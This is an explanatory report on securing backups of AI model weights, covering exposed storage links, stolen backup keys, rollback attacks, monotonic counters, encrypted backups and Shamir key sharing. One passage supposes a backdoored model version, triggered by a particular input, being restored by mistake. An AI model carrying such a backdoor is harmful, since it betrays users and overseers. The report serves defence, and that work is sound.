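A backup of a whole computer includes the passwords and keys stored on it. A thief who gets the backup may be able to use them to get into other systems, including ones the owner never backed up.

AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed backups of two employees' workstations when they gave the public a link for downloading some image-recognition models. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, such a link can contain a signed token that sets what its holder may do and for how long. This link opened the entire storage account, which held 38 TB of other data, including the backups. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The security company Wiz found the exposure in June 2023 and describes it in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

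Microsoft (2023) confirmed the exposure and concluded that it had affected no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither company mentions unreleased model weights among the files. Still, the case resembles an AI laboratory's situation, because researchers were sharing models from a storage account that also held private backups.

The link first appeared on GitHub in July 2020 and worked for most of the next three years. In October 2021 someone extended its expiry date to 2051. Azure kept no central record of such links, so the storage account would have looked private to an administrator who checked it. By the time Microsoft investigated, the two employees had left the company, but the backups of their machines remained.

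The link also let its holder change or delete files. According to Wiz, an attacker could have added malicious code to the models, which would have run on the computers of people who downloaded and used them. A badly protected backup can therefore threaten the integrity of weights as well as their confidentiality. A laboratory that restores weights from such a backup should check the file against a hash stored somewhere else, because an attacker who could replace the file might also replace a hash kept beside it.

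Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it, and now recommends links that cover only the files a user needs and expire within an hour. Wiz also recommends a separate storage account for anything shared with outsiders. A separate account would have helped most in this case, because even a link with excessive permissions would not have exposed private backups.

LastPass, which makes a password manager, had taken more care to separate its keys from its data. It ran its live service in its own data centres and used Amazon's cloud only for backups, which an intruder stole in 2022. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the company about £1.2 million and described the events in its *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025).

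To read the backup database, someone needed an access key for the Amazon account and the storage key that encrypted the backups. LastPass kept the storage key itself encrypted, so a decryption key was necessary as well. LastPass stored these items separately:

| Item | Where LastPass kept it | How the intruder got it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage key, in encrypted form | A source code repository | Through a software developer's laptop |
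| Decryption key | The work password vaults of four senior employees | From one engineer's vault |
| Amazon access key | Outside the source code repositories | From the same engineer's vault |

In August 2022, the intruder copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, one of which contained the encrypted storage key. LastPass believed the backups were still safe because the decryption key was in the four employees' vaults (ICO, 2025). It also replaced the Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August.

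But by then an intruder had broken into the home computer of one of the four through a known flaw in its media software. A hidden program recorded the engineer's master password, which opened both a personal vault and a work vault. On 20 August, two days after LastPass finished replacing the access keys, the intruder exported the work vault, which contained both missing items.

Alberta's privacy regulator, the OIPC, quotes a LastPass notice listing five parts of the backup database that the intruder copied between 8 and 22 September. They were dated from 20 August to 16 September, all after the break-in at the engineer's home, because LastPass's routine backups kept adding new data to a store the intruder could already open. A laboratory in the same position could lose a model that it had not finished training when the intruder arrived.

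LastPass had another layer of protection, because customers' devices encrypt stored passwords with a key made from a master password that LastPass never receives. The ICO found no evidence that the intruder had read the stored passwords in unencrypted form, although anyone who has the files can keep trying to guess weak master passwords. A laboratory cannot fully copy this design, because its own servers must decrypt the weights to use them. But it can make sure that no single employee's vault contains everything needed to open a backup.

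### Weaker monitoring and forgotten copies

Security teams tend to watch live systems more closely than backups. In October 2022, Amazon's monitoring service raised an alert about unusual activity in the LastPass cloud account. Under the company's standard procedure, the alert went to a mailing list, but only one person on it worked for LastPass. The others worked for GoTo, the business LastPass was separating from, and nobody was sure who should respond. According to the ICO, the LastPass security team did not learn of the alert for 18 days.

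The intruder had finished copying the backups more than three weeks before the alert, so a faster response would not have prevented the theft. The monitoring missed the copying, perhaps because the intruder was using valid keys. In Microsoft's case, an automatic scan of the company's public code found the dangerous link, but the system marked it as a false alarm. Microsoft has since corrected the fault.

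SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels, requires a log of which account accessed the weights, or the storage unit that holds them, and when. A log on the primary store will not record someone reading a snapshot on another machine, so each copy needs its own log.

The size of the weights is also less useful for detecting theft from a backup system. Such a system may move 2 TB every night, so a thief's transfer could look routine.

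Forgotten copies aren't protected by better alerts or by giving backups the same permissions as the original, because someone has to know a copy exists before they can secure or monitor it. RAND mentions companies that threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. It also describes how a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street in 2017. The stick held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen.

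Crash dumps are easy to overlook. When a program fails, the computer can save the contents of its memory in a crash dump so that engineers can look for the fault. A dump from a server that runs a model could contain some or all of the weights, and engineers may move it to a less protected system.

The evidence is weak for Microsoft's explanation of a 2023 attack that is often given as an example of this danger. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and links to China, obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens and reach the email accounts of dozens of organisations. In September 2023, Microsoft said that the key had entered a crash dump by mistake. It said engineers had then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging system on the corporate network, where the group probably found it.

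In March 2024, Microsoft revised that explanation because it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading theory was still that the key had left the secure environment through an operational error. The following month, a US government review board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Longer log retention might have settled the matter, but Microsoft had not kept the relevant logs. Crash dumps remain a plausible way for weights to escape, but it has not been proven that Storm-0558 got the key from one.

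### Recovery environments that unlock the disk

Some recovery tools give access to the original data without making a copy. Windows has a small repair system, the Windows Recovery Environment, which starts when Windows itself cannot. Many Windows computers use BitLocker, which encrypts the whole disk so that a thief cannot read it. A repair tool may need to read a damaged disk that BitLocker is meant to keep closed to anything Microsoft does not trust.

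Microsoft redesigned the recovery environment to work with encrypted disks. According to DEF CON's summary of the talk *BitUnlocker* (2025), Microsoft's security researchers then looked for weaknesses that these changes might have introduced. iTnews' *"BitUnlocker" full-volume encryption bypass found by Microsoft researchers* reports that they found four. All four could be used to exploit the trust between BitLocker and the recovery environment, and at least one could have let someone with physical access to the computer bypass the encryption entirely.

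Leviev (2025), in *BitUnlocker*, attributes the problems to how the recovery environment handled certain startup and configuration files. Microsoft fixed the flaws in July 2025, before the researchers presented their work. The fix may not fully protect every machine. Azerbaijan's computer emergency team later described a tool that bypasses it on some updated computers by reverting to older software (*New "BitUnlocker" attack targeting BitLocker encryption on Windows 11 discovered*).

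Requiring a PIN before the computer unlocks its disk gives stronger protection, because a thief then needs the PIN as well as the machine. But a server set up this way cannot restart by itself after a power cut. Someone has to enter the PIN or provide a secure way to supply it remotely, and the delay adds to the recovery time.

AI servers mostly run Linux, so the BitLocker flaws matter more for staff laptops than for the machines that hold weights. But servers have recovery routes too. Many data centre machines have a separate management controller that lets an administrator restart them or load different software remotely, and many cloud services offer a rescue mode for machines that will not start. A laboratory has to guard these routes as carefully as the normal login.

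RAND lists alternative access routes as a separate method of attack and finds that organisations often neglect them. In one of its examples, hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the administration consoles for their server clusters open to the internet without a password. Emergency access procedures for staff can create a similar weakness.

### Giving backups the same permissions as the original

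Giving every backup the same permissions as the original would considerably reduce these problems. In the example of the 2 TB model, the laboratory could restore its test copy to a system that only the original six people can use. That would remove the 25 engineers' access and cut the number of possible readers from 40 to 15.

The other nine are the storage and backup administrators. They can reach the file because they run the equipment, and changing the access list would not affect that. To exclude them, the laboratory would have to encrypt the weights with a key they cannot use.

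| Failure | Would matching permissions repair it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people can open the backup account or test system | Yes, while the laboratory keeps the lists up to date | Deleting test restores straight after the test |
| Backup software and its administrators can read everything | No | Encrypting the weights before the software reads them |
| Someone attaches a snapshot to another machine | Partly, if the same few people control attaching and sharing | Encrypting snapshots with a separately controlled key |
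| An old snapshot keeps old permissions | Only if someone also corrects or deletes the snapshot | Reviewing snapshots whenever permissions change |
| The backup contains keys, or one person holds all its keys | No | Keeping keys out of backups and dividing them between people |
| Nobody notices unusual access to the backup | No | Sending alerts to the team that guards the original |
| Everyone has forgotten the copy | No | Keeping an inventory of copies |
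| A recovery environment unlocks the disk | No | Updating it, requiring a PIN and restricting physical access |

Giving the backup the same permissions as the original can also make recovery harder. Those permissions usually depend on the laboratory's login system, which verifies people's identities. If an attack disables that system, nobody may be able to open the backup when the laboratory most needs it. The backup therefore needs a way in that works without the login system, and someone has to protect that route too.

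The rules for deleting the backup should also differ from those for the original, because if they were identical, an attacker could destroy both copies with one stolen password. A laboratory should let as few people as possible read the backup, and give permission to delete it to someone who cannot delete the original.

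## How restoring an old state can undo later security decisions

An old backup can do harm without anyone stealing it. If a laboratory restores a whole machine from January's copy, the machine goes back to January's accounts, passwords, software and firewall rules. Later security decisions have no effect on that machine until someone applies them again.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum described this problem in *When Virtual is Harder than Real* (2005), when virtual machines were spreading. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, so its owner can save its whole state as a file and return to it later. Security tools were designed on the assumption that a machine never returns to an earlier state, so patches stay installed and closed accounts stay closed. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that restoring an earlier state could reopen patched flaws, revive disabled accounts and retired encryption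 keys, and bring back malicious code that someone had removed.

Restoring a machine also does not erase what an attacker has learned. If an eavesdropper recorded a one-time password in April and the server returns to its March state, the password works again. Some signature methods need a fresh random number for each signature. A machine restored to the moment after it picked a number may use that number twice, and anyone who sees both signatures can calculate the secret signing key. A laboratory that signs its models on a virtual machine could expose its signing key this way.

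### An image from January, restored in May

Suppose a laboratory has a server that fetches weights from a guarded store and passes them to the machines that process customer requests. On 12 January, engineers make a recovery image of the server. On 9 March, an engineer leaves, so administrators delete her account on the server and replace a weight-store key that she knew. On 20 April, they patch a flaw that lets anyone on the network run commands on the server. The server's disk fails on 18 May, and someone restores the January image.

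| Item | Before the disk failed | After the restore |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's account | Deleted | Works, with her January password |
| The flaw | Patched | Open |
| The server's key to the weight store | The new key | The old key, which the store rejects |

The flaw is probably the most urgent problem, because attackers have had four weeks to study the patch and work out how to exploit the flaw. The old key is a less obvious risk. By itself it only stops the server from working, but an administrator trying to end the outage might make the store accept it again, and then the former engineer's copy would work too.

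The account returns only because the laboratory kept it on the server. If the server checked logins against a central directory, the March decision would still apply. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed this kind of remedy, which keeps accounts, firewall rules and similar settings in storage that a restore does not change. But the directory also needs backups, and restoring an old one could reactivate former employees' accounts across the whole organisation.

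### A safe order for the restore

1. Restore the image on a network with no connection to the internet or to production systems, so that nobody outside can use the open flaw.
2. Apply the current permissions from a record kept outside the image. This removes the engineer's account.
3. Replace the passwords and keys that came back with the image.
4. Install every patch released since January, from files that engineers bring into the isolated network.
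5. Verify the accounts, software versions and weights against outside records, and scan for malicious code.
6. Reconnect the server.

Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery*, a guide to rebuilding the central directory of a Windows network, contains many of the same precautions. It tells administrators to verify the restored data before the machine joins the production network, and to reset all administrator passwords if they suspect an attack. Commvault's *Manual Runbook Steps for Active Directory Forest Recovery* gives another reason to isolate the recovered servers, which may pick up the old directory's corruption again if they can reach it. The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *RC.RP-05*, also calls for checking that the organisation has fixed the cause of the incident before restored systems return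 to use.

Some of these steps take a long time. One account in a Windows directory protects the tickets that prove users' identities, and Microsoft tells administrators to reset its password twice, ten hours apart. The directory stores the previous password as well as the current one, so a single reset leaves the old one usable. A laboratory that wants both resets done before it reconnects cannot meet an eight-hour recovery time objective.

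The order also works only if the image is clean. If the image contains malicious code, the attacker may get the new passwords from step 3 when the server reconnects. After a suspected break-in, it is safer to build a new server from fresh software and copy only the necessary data from the image. This is fairly practical for a server that holds finished weights, because engineers can check the weight files separately.

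### When the model is out of date

Suppose the January server ran version 7 of a model. In April, testers found a backdoor in it, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and the laboratory replaced it with version 8. The restored server may go back to version 7, and no software patch will correct that. This can happen even if the image does not contain the weights, because an old settings file that names version 7 can cause the server to load that version if it is still in the store. Customers might not notice, since the two versions would answer most questions similarly.

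Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person check permissions, version control and approvals before a model goes into production, partly so that nobody releases a wrong or unapproved model by accident. A restore can bypass that check because the old version already passed it, perhaps months earlier. A laboratory can avoid this by treating each restore of a model server as a new release that needs its own approval.

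A rule of always restoring the newest checkpoint can preserve an intruder's changes. If an intruder altered a training run on 2 February and the team found out in May, every checkpoint saved since then may carry the alteration. The team has to restore a checkpoint from January and repeat the training done after it.

### What a signed manifest proves

A manifest is a list of the files that make up a model, with a hash of each file and the model's name and version. The developer signs the list with a private key. Before a server loads the model, it checks the signature with the matching public key, then recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the list. The hashes reveal any change to the files, and the signature reveals any change to the list. Because one signature covers the whole list, an attacker also cannot mix genuine files from different checkpoints.

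*CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) measured SHA-256, a common hash function, at about 1 GB per second. At that rate, checking a 2 TB model takes about half an hour, although engineers can shorten this by checking many files in parallel.

A valid signature shows that the developer signed these files at some point, but not that they are still current. The manifest for version 7 was valid in January and remains valid after the laboratory withdraws the model, because the withdrawal does not change the files. Dating the manifest does not solve this, because a server cannot determine from the date whether the developer has signed anything newer. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (2025) describes the same limit in secure processors, which can confirm that they wrote a stored state but not that it is the latest one. Similarly, if the developer recorded a file's hash after the file was tampered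 with, the tampered file will match.

The laboratory could make each signature expire after 30 days and renew it only for approved versions. An attacker could then load a withdrawn model for at most 30 days. But the server would need a clock that the attacker cannot set back, and if the signing system were down for more than 30 days, the laboratory's backups of approved versions would also stop loading.

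An attacker who controls the storage can also get around a list of withdrawn versions by supplying an old list along with the old model, as Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*. Both have valid signatures, and the old list does not mention the withdrawal. The server therefore needs at least one piece of information that nobody can return to an earlier state.

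### Monotonic counters

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) defines a rollback attack as one in which untrusted software gives a protected program an old snapshot of its state. The snapshot is genuine, but restoring the program from it loses all later changes, such as a new password.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only increase. Suppose the counter stands at 41, and the server has a signed record, labelled 41, that names version 7 as the approved model. To withdraw version 7, the laboratory signs a new record, labelled 42, that names version 8, and raises the counter to 42. When the server starts, it accepts a record only if the signature is valid and the label equals the counter. If an attacker supplies record 41, the server rejects it because the label no longer matches, even though the signature is still valid.

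The record can be very small, because a hash of the manifest is enough to identify terabytes of weights. It also changes rarely, which helps because the hardware that stores it can be written only a limited number of times. Parno and colleagues worked with the security chips in ordinary computers of the time, whose permanent memory could survive about 100,000 writes. One write per second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. The memory would last more than 270 years if a laboratory approved one model a day, but under four years if it updated the record at every checkpoint, 19 minutes apart.

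### How a crash can lock out the owner

The counter and the record are in different places, so the server has to update one before the other. If it raises the counter first and the power fails before it saves the new record, the counter is at 42 but the latest record on disk is number 41. The server will then reject every record the laboratory has, and because nobody can lower the counter, the laboratory loses access even though nobody attacked it.

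Saving the record first avoids the lockout, because after a crash the counter is still at 41 and record 41 still works. But attackers can cause crashes on purpose. Parno and colleagues give the example of a program that limits wrong password guesses. An attacker makes a guess, judges from the program's response time whether it was wrong, and cuts the power before the program counts it. By repeating this, the attacker gets unlimited guesses.

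*Memoir* solves the problem by storing a summary of every request the program has received, in place of a simple count. If rₙ is the latest request and Hₙ₋₁ the previous summary, the new summary is

Hₙ = Hash(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

where ‖ means that the program joins the two before hashing them. The ordinary software saves the old snapshot and the new request to disk before the protected program runs. After a crash, it hands both back. The protected program combines the old summary with the request, and if the result equals the summary in protected memory, it runs the request again. An attacker who substitutes a different request gets a different hash. Repeating the original request reveals nothing new, because the program always gives the same result for the same input.

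Parno and colleagues produced machine-checked proofs of this design's safety and measured that it added 76 milliseconds to each request. The design would suit a record of approved models but not a training run, because repeating a step on thousands of chips may give slightly different weights.

Strackx and Piessens's *Ariadne* (2016) aimed for a simpler mechanism with the same guarantee that, after a crash, the program either recovers its last stored state or stops because it has detected tampering. As Burke and colleagues describe it, the recovery procedure always raises the counter by two. If the counter was at 41 when the power failed, it moves to 43, so any record that an attacker prepared for 42 by crashing the machine at a chosen moment is useless.

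### Confidential virtual machines and accelerators

A laboratory that runs its model on rented servers may use a confidential virtual machine, in which the processor encrypts the memory so that the cloud company cannot read it. This protection does not cover the disks. A dishonest operator could shut the machine down and restart it with last month's disk, and encryption would not reveal the change.

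The processor cannot solve this alone because, as Burke and colleagues note, Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology have no built-in monotonic counter. CVM-Store, a storage system by Sommer and colleagues, gets its count from a separate trusted service. Contacting the service for every write would be slow, so the system groups writes into batches. After a forced crash, the operator can return the machine only to the last batch that the service confirmed. The machine loses at most one batch if it waits for each confirmation, or two if it keeps working in the meantime. The counter interval in their tests was 1 to 281 milliseconds, so the loss is tiny compared with the hours between many backups. For large files, writing was about 1% slower than on an unprotected disk, and reading was 1% to 19% slower.

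A newer standard called TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine verify an accelerator, such as a GPU, and encrypt traffic over the accelerator's own link to the processor. Sommer and colleagues report that TDISP is not yet widely available and does not protect stored data. Weights could therefore travel securely from disk to GPU and still be the wrong version.

A disaster can also destroy an outside counter. Restoring the counter from an old backup would lower the count, which is what an attacker wants. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) uses several machines that help one another detect old states. Keeping those machines in different buildings would protect the count from a single fire.

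### Recovery drives that no longer start

This conflict between rollback protection and recovery already exists on Windows computers. SafeBreach's *Windows Downdate* (2024) reports that in 2023 malicious software called BlackLotus replaced the Windows boot manager, the program that starts the operating system, with an older version that had a known flaw. The old version had a genuine Microsoft signature, so computers accepted it.

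Microsoft responded by letting owners revoke the certificate used for the old signatures. It also added a version number to the computer's firmware, the built-in software that runs before Windows. As Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) explains, a newer boot manager compares its version number with the one in the firmware and will not run if its own is lower. Reformatting the disk does not undo the revocation.

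The same check blocks owners trying to repair their computers. Dell's *Windows Update KB5025885 Prevents Reinstallation of Microsoft Windows* warns that older recovery drives and Windows backups will not start after the revocation. If the April patch in the example above had included such a change, the January image might not have started, which would have kept the flaw closed but prolonged the outage. Microsoft tells owners to make a new recovery drive before applying the revocation and to update their recovery media each time the version number rises. A laboratory that uses similar protection on its servers should test its recovery images after every such change, or it may discover the problem during an emergency.

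### Distinguishing an authorised rollback from an attack

A laboratory cannot forbid all rollbacks. Engineers on a large training run may have to return to a checkpoint several times a day, as Meta's did with Llama 3, and companies return to an earlier release when a new one fails. The restored files are identical whether an administrator or an attacker restored them, so a server cannot distinguish an authorized restore from an attack by examining the files. It needs a record of approval that the restore does not change.

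Burke and colleagues built a system called Rebound to keep such a record. It records an approved rollback as a new entry, so the counter still rises. Suppose version 8 of the model keeps crashing, version 7 has the backdoor, and version 6 is sound. The counter is at 42 when an administrator asks to return to version 6. Rebound writes entry 43, which names version 6 and notes where it came from. If the administrator asks for version 7 instead, Rebound blocks the request because that version is permanently marked as withdrawn.

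Rebound keeps the version history, the list of snapshots and a log of who asked for each change and why. It combines the hashes of all three into one and ties that hash to the counter. An attacker therefore cannot pair the current log with an old list of permitted versions.

In tests on software releases, a rollback took about 20 seconds, of which Rebound accounted for less than one second. The releases were far smaller than a frontier model, so a laboratory would have to allow extra time to hash its weights. Rebound also cannot stop an authorized administrator from misusing rollbacks, although the log will record who did it. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two of three people to approve a withdrawal, and a laboratory could apply the same rule to restores.

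The record of approvals is much easier to protect from loss than the weights. It contains names, hashes and decisions, so a thief could not use it to run the model. A laboratory can keep signed copies in many places, including with people who have no access to the weights. Some copies will be out of date, but an attacker who wants to pass off an old one as current has to hide every newer one. If a fire destroys the counter, the custodian can collect the surviving copies, find the valid one with the highest number, and start a new counter above that number.

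## Encrypting backups and keeping the keys recoverable

If a laboratory encrypts its weights before copying them, it can store copies in many places without giving thieves more readable copies to steal. But losing the 32-byte key would make every encrypted copy of a 2 TB model unreadable, so the laboratory has to protect the key from both theft and loss. This is easier than protecting the weights because a key is small enough to divide among people, carry by hand and lock in a safe.

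### Two layers of keys

Large storage systems usually encrypt data in two layers. A data key encrypts the weights, and a key-encryption key encrypts the data key. The key-encryption key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Making an encrypted backup takes four steps:

1. A machine that holds the weights generates a random data key of 256 bits, or 32 bytes.
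2. It encrypts the weight files with the data key, which produces the ciphertext.
3. It sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it and returns a wrapped key.
4. It stores the wrapped key with the ciphertext and erases the readable data key.

To restore the backup, a machine sends the wrapped data key to the HSM. If the machine has permission, the HSM decrypts the key and returns it, and the machine uses it to decrypt the weights. A thief therefore needs both the ciphertext and permission to use the HSM. The nine storage and backup administrators in the earlier example could still copy the file but no longer read it.

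The second layer makes the keys easier to manage. HSMs are built for short messages and would be slow to process 2 TB. When a laboratory replaces the key-encryption key, it re-encrypts only a few dozen bytes for each backup. It can also give each model its own data key, so that a leaked data key exposes only that model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running encrypted models, warns that model weights are large enough to reach the usage limits of ciphers. AES-GCM, a common encryption method that also detects altered data, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one operation. Backup software that uses it must therefore split a 2 TB file into at least 30 parts. Each part needs a different starting number, because repeating a number under the same key can expose the data.

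### Who can use the HSM

An intruder who cannot extract a key from an HSM may still be able to use the key. If LastPass had kept its decryption key in an HSM, the engineer's stolen vault might instead have contained a login to the HSM, which the intruder could have used to make the HSM decrypt the storage key. But the HSM would have logged the request, and LastPass could have cancelled the login, which it could not do with a copied key.

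Anyone who controls access to the HSM can also give themselves access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key's access policy and decrypts the weights. The laboratory can reduce this risk by keeping the key service somewhere else. The key service is the system that holds the key-encryption key and handles requests to use it.

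| Where the key service runs | Who could misuse it | What could make the key unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company that hosts the model | An intruder in the laboratory's cloud account, or the cloud company | Closure of the account |
| A machine that the laboratory runs elsewhere | The laboratory's administrators, or an intruder who finds a flaw in the service | Failure of the machine or its network connection |
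| A hardware-protected area of the server that runs the model | Someone who defeats the hardware protection | Destruction of the server, and in some designs a power cut |

The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, and the other two are harder to build securely. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to decrypt the weights. This suits backups better than working copies, because a laboratory seldom opens a backup. The recovery time objective then has to include the time needed to bring the service online.

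### Shamir's threshold scheme

An HSM can burn or break, so the laboratory needs a backup of the key-encryption key too. If the laboratory encrypted that backup with another key, it would need a backup of that key as well.

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a problem that applies equally to model weights. Keeping a key in a single well-guarded place is most secure, but one accident or sudden death can then make it inaccessible. Storing copies in several places prevents that but increases the danger of a breach. Shamir's solution, called a k-of-n threshold scheme, is to divide the key into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

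Physical locks can do the same thing, but awkwardly. Shamir cites a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

The mathematical version relies on a property of curves. Two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To divide a secret number D, Shamir chooses random coefficients a₁ to aₖ₋₁ and forms

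q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Share 1 is q(1), share 2 is q(2), and so on. The secret is q(0), the height where the curve crosses the vertical axis. Anyone with k shares can find the curve and read off the secret.

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p, which has to be larger than both the secret and the number of shares. Take p = 17, a secret of 13 and a 2-of-3 scheme, so that the curve is a line. If the random slope is 9, the shares are:

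- q(1) = 13 + 9 = 22, which leaves 5
- q(2) = 13 + 18 = 31, which leaves 14
- q(3) = 13 + 27 = 40, which leaves 6

The holders of the first two shares subtract 5 from 14 to get the slope, 9. They then go back one step from the first share, 5 − 9 = −4, and add 17 to get 13.

A person who has only the first share, 5, learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 5, and if it were 1, the slope would be 4. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. A faster computer does not help, because the secrecy does not depend on a calculation being hard. A real scheme works the same way with a prime of more than 256 bits, and each share is about the same length as the key.

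The basic scheme works only if holders submit their real shares. Tompa and Woll, in *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters*, showed that it is not secure against holders who lie, and proposed a small modification to address this. In the example, suppose the second holder submits 15 rather than 14. The calculation then gives 12 instead of 13. The cheat knows that raising the share by one lowers the result by one, so the cheat alone learns the real secret. If the holders enter their shares into an HSM that never displays the result, the cheat can still block the recovery but can't learn the key this way.

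An HSM also protects the key while it is in use. The whole key has to exist somewhere at that moment, and if it is on an ordinary laptop, an intruder could copy it.

### Choosing the numbers

Suppose that within a year each custodian has a 5% chance of losing a share and a 2% chance that a thief obtains it, independently of the others. These rates are illustrative. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the key is lost if at least two of the three shares are lost, which has a probability of

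3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73%

The same formula with 2% gives the chance of a leak.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 2% |
| Two holders, each with the whole key | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |

Giving a second person the whole key nearly doubles the chance of a leak. Splitting the key among three people and requiring all three shares makes a leak very unlikely but almost triples the chance of loss. A 2-of-3 scheme lowers both risks compared with a single holder, and 3-of-5 lowers them further. Both schemes follow Shamir's suggestion of setting n to 2k − 1, so the owner can recover the key after losing k − 1 shares, and the key stays secret even if another k − 1 are exposed.

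A larger group takes more effort, and its advantage shrinks if nobody checks the shares. After five years without a check, each custodian's chance of having lost a share is about 23%, and the chance that a 3-of-5 key is lost reaches 8%. Checking every year and promptly replacing missing shares lowers the chance of losing the key to about 0.6% over the same five years.

Checking the shares does not reveal whether someone has secretly copied one. To protect against this, Shamir proposed periodically issuing new shares of the same secret, using a new curve that crosses the axis at the same height. Shares from different curves cannot be combined, so a thief who steals one share each year never collects enough. At the rates above, issuing new shares every year would reduce the five-year chance of a leak from 0.76% to about 0.04%. The custodians have to destroy the old shares, including any in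 backups of their own computers, or a thief could still collect enough of them.

### When the custodians are not independent

Shamir pointed out that an organisation could give senior people more than one share, so that a company president could act alone. This can also happen by accident. If one custodian in a 3-of-5 scheme manages another and can obtain that person's share on request, the manager effectively holds two shares and needs only one of the other three custodians to approve a restore. The chance of a leak rises from 0.008% to 0.12%, and if the manager's two shares are always lost together, the chance of loss rises to 0.73%. Both figures are the same as for 2-of-3, although the laboratory has five shares to look after.

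A common supplier can increase the risk more. Suppose all five custodians keep their shares on the same model of security device, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw exposes the contents of every device. The key's annual chance of leaking then rises to about 1%, roughly 130 times the calculated figure. Adding custodians who use the same device would not reduce this risk. A laboratory gets more protection from using two kinds of storage and custodians who report to different people.

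Collusion is harder to estimate than theft, because a 2% chance per person does not account for one custodian persuading another. Colleagues in a small team may trust one another enough to hand over a share without asking questions. Independent outsiders are less likely to do so, but they take longer to assemble in an emergency.

### A lost share in a cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election in 2025 using Helios, a voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key material, and all three had to take part in decrypting the result. This prevented any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes, according to the IACR's announcement, which *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces. One trustee irretrievably lost a private key, so the association could not obtain the result.

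This was a 3-of-3 arrangement, which at a 5% loss rate would fail about one time in seven. IACR members understood the mathematics as well as anyone, but according to heise online's *WTF*, they apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

The IACR declared the election void and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the IACR also adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees. On the illustrative rates, the new threshold makes loss about 20 times less likely and a leak about 150 times more likely. The trade-off is still reasonable because the chance of a leak stays near 0.1%.

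The voters could vote again, so the mistake delayed the association by about a month. A laboratory whose only surviving copies of a model's weights were encrypted under such a key would have to retrain the model.

### How the internet's root key is backed up

Few organisations publish how they back up an important key, but the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) does. It manages the root key, which is at the top of the system that lets computers verify internet addresses. The root key signs other keys at ceremonies normally held every three months.

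IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires two guarded sites, each with spare equipment. Staff export the root key from the HSM in encrypted form, onto two smartcards or two backup HSMs for each site. Seven people from separate organisations, none affiliated with the companies that run the system, each hold a share of the key that encrypts the export, and any five shares can rebuild it. Each holder must prove every year that they still have their share. If IANA loses track of a smartcard or backup HSM on its way to a site, it treats the root key stored there as compromised and does not put that key into service.

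Routine use requires only three of the seven officers to activate an HSM, because the device stays in a guarded building that a thief would also have to enter. The policy publishes the PIN for the officers' smartcards, 11223344, so the protection comes from the cards and the safes. The 5-of-7 key needs more protection because anyone with that key and a stolen backup could extract the root key elsewhere. At the earlier rates, a 5-of-7 key has a 0.38% chance of being lost and about a 1 in 15 million chance of leaking.

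The policy includes separate secrets for two makes of HSM. HSMs of different makes often cannot read each other's backups, so a laboratory should keep a spare of the same make or test that another make can load the key.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

Despite this preparation, a ceremony in El Segundo, California, was delayed in February 2020. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that staff found a fault in one of the safes the day before. The safes held materials for the ceremony, including the HSMs with the key. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), technicians had been replacing old locks that the manufacturer no longer supported. They were about to open the old lock for the last time when it failed, and they had to drill into the safe.

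The ceremony began a little over three days late, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). Internet users didn't notice, because it was producing signatures for a quarter still six weeks away. IANA could also have moved the ceremony to its second site in Virginia. But even if every officer had been in El Segundo with a working card, the ceremony there would still have had to wait for the safe to be opened. A laboratory has the same weakness if it divides its key among five people but keeps its only HSM in one safe.

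Pandemic restrictions made it hard for the officers to travel to the next ceremony, in April, so staff stood in for them. The Register (2020) reports that this ceremony produced nine months' worth of signatures because nobody knew when a normal one would be possible. Choosing custodians from separate organisations had reduced the risk of collusion, but it did not protect against an event that kept all of them at home.

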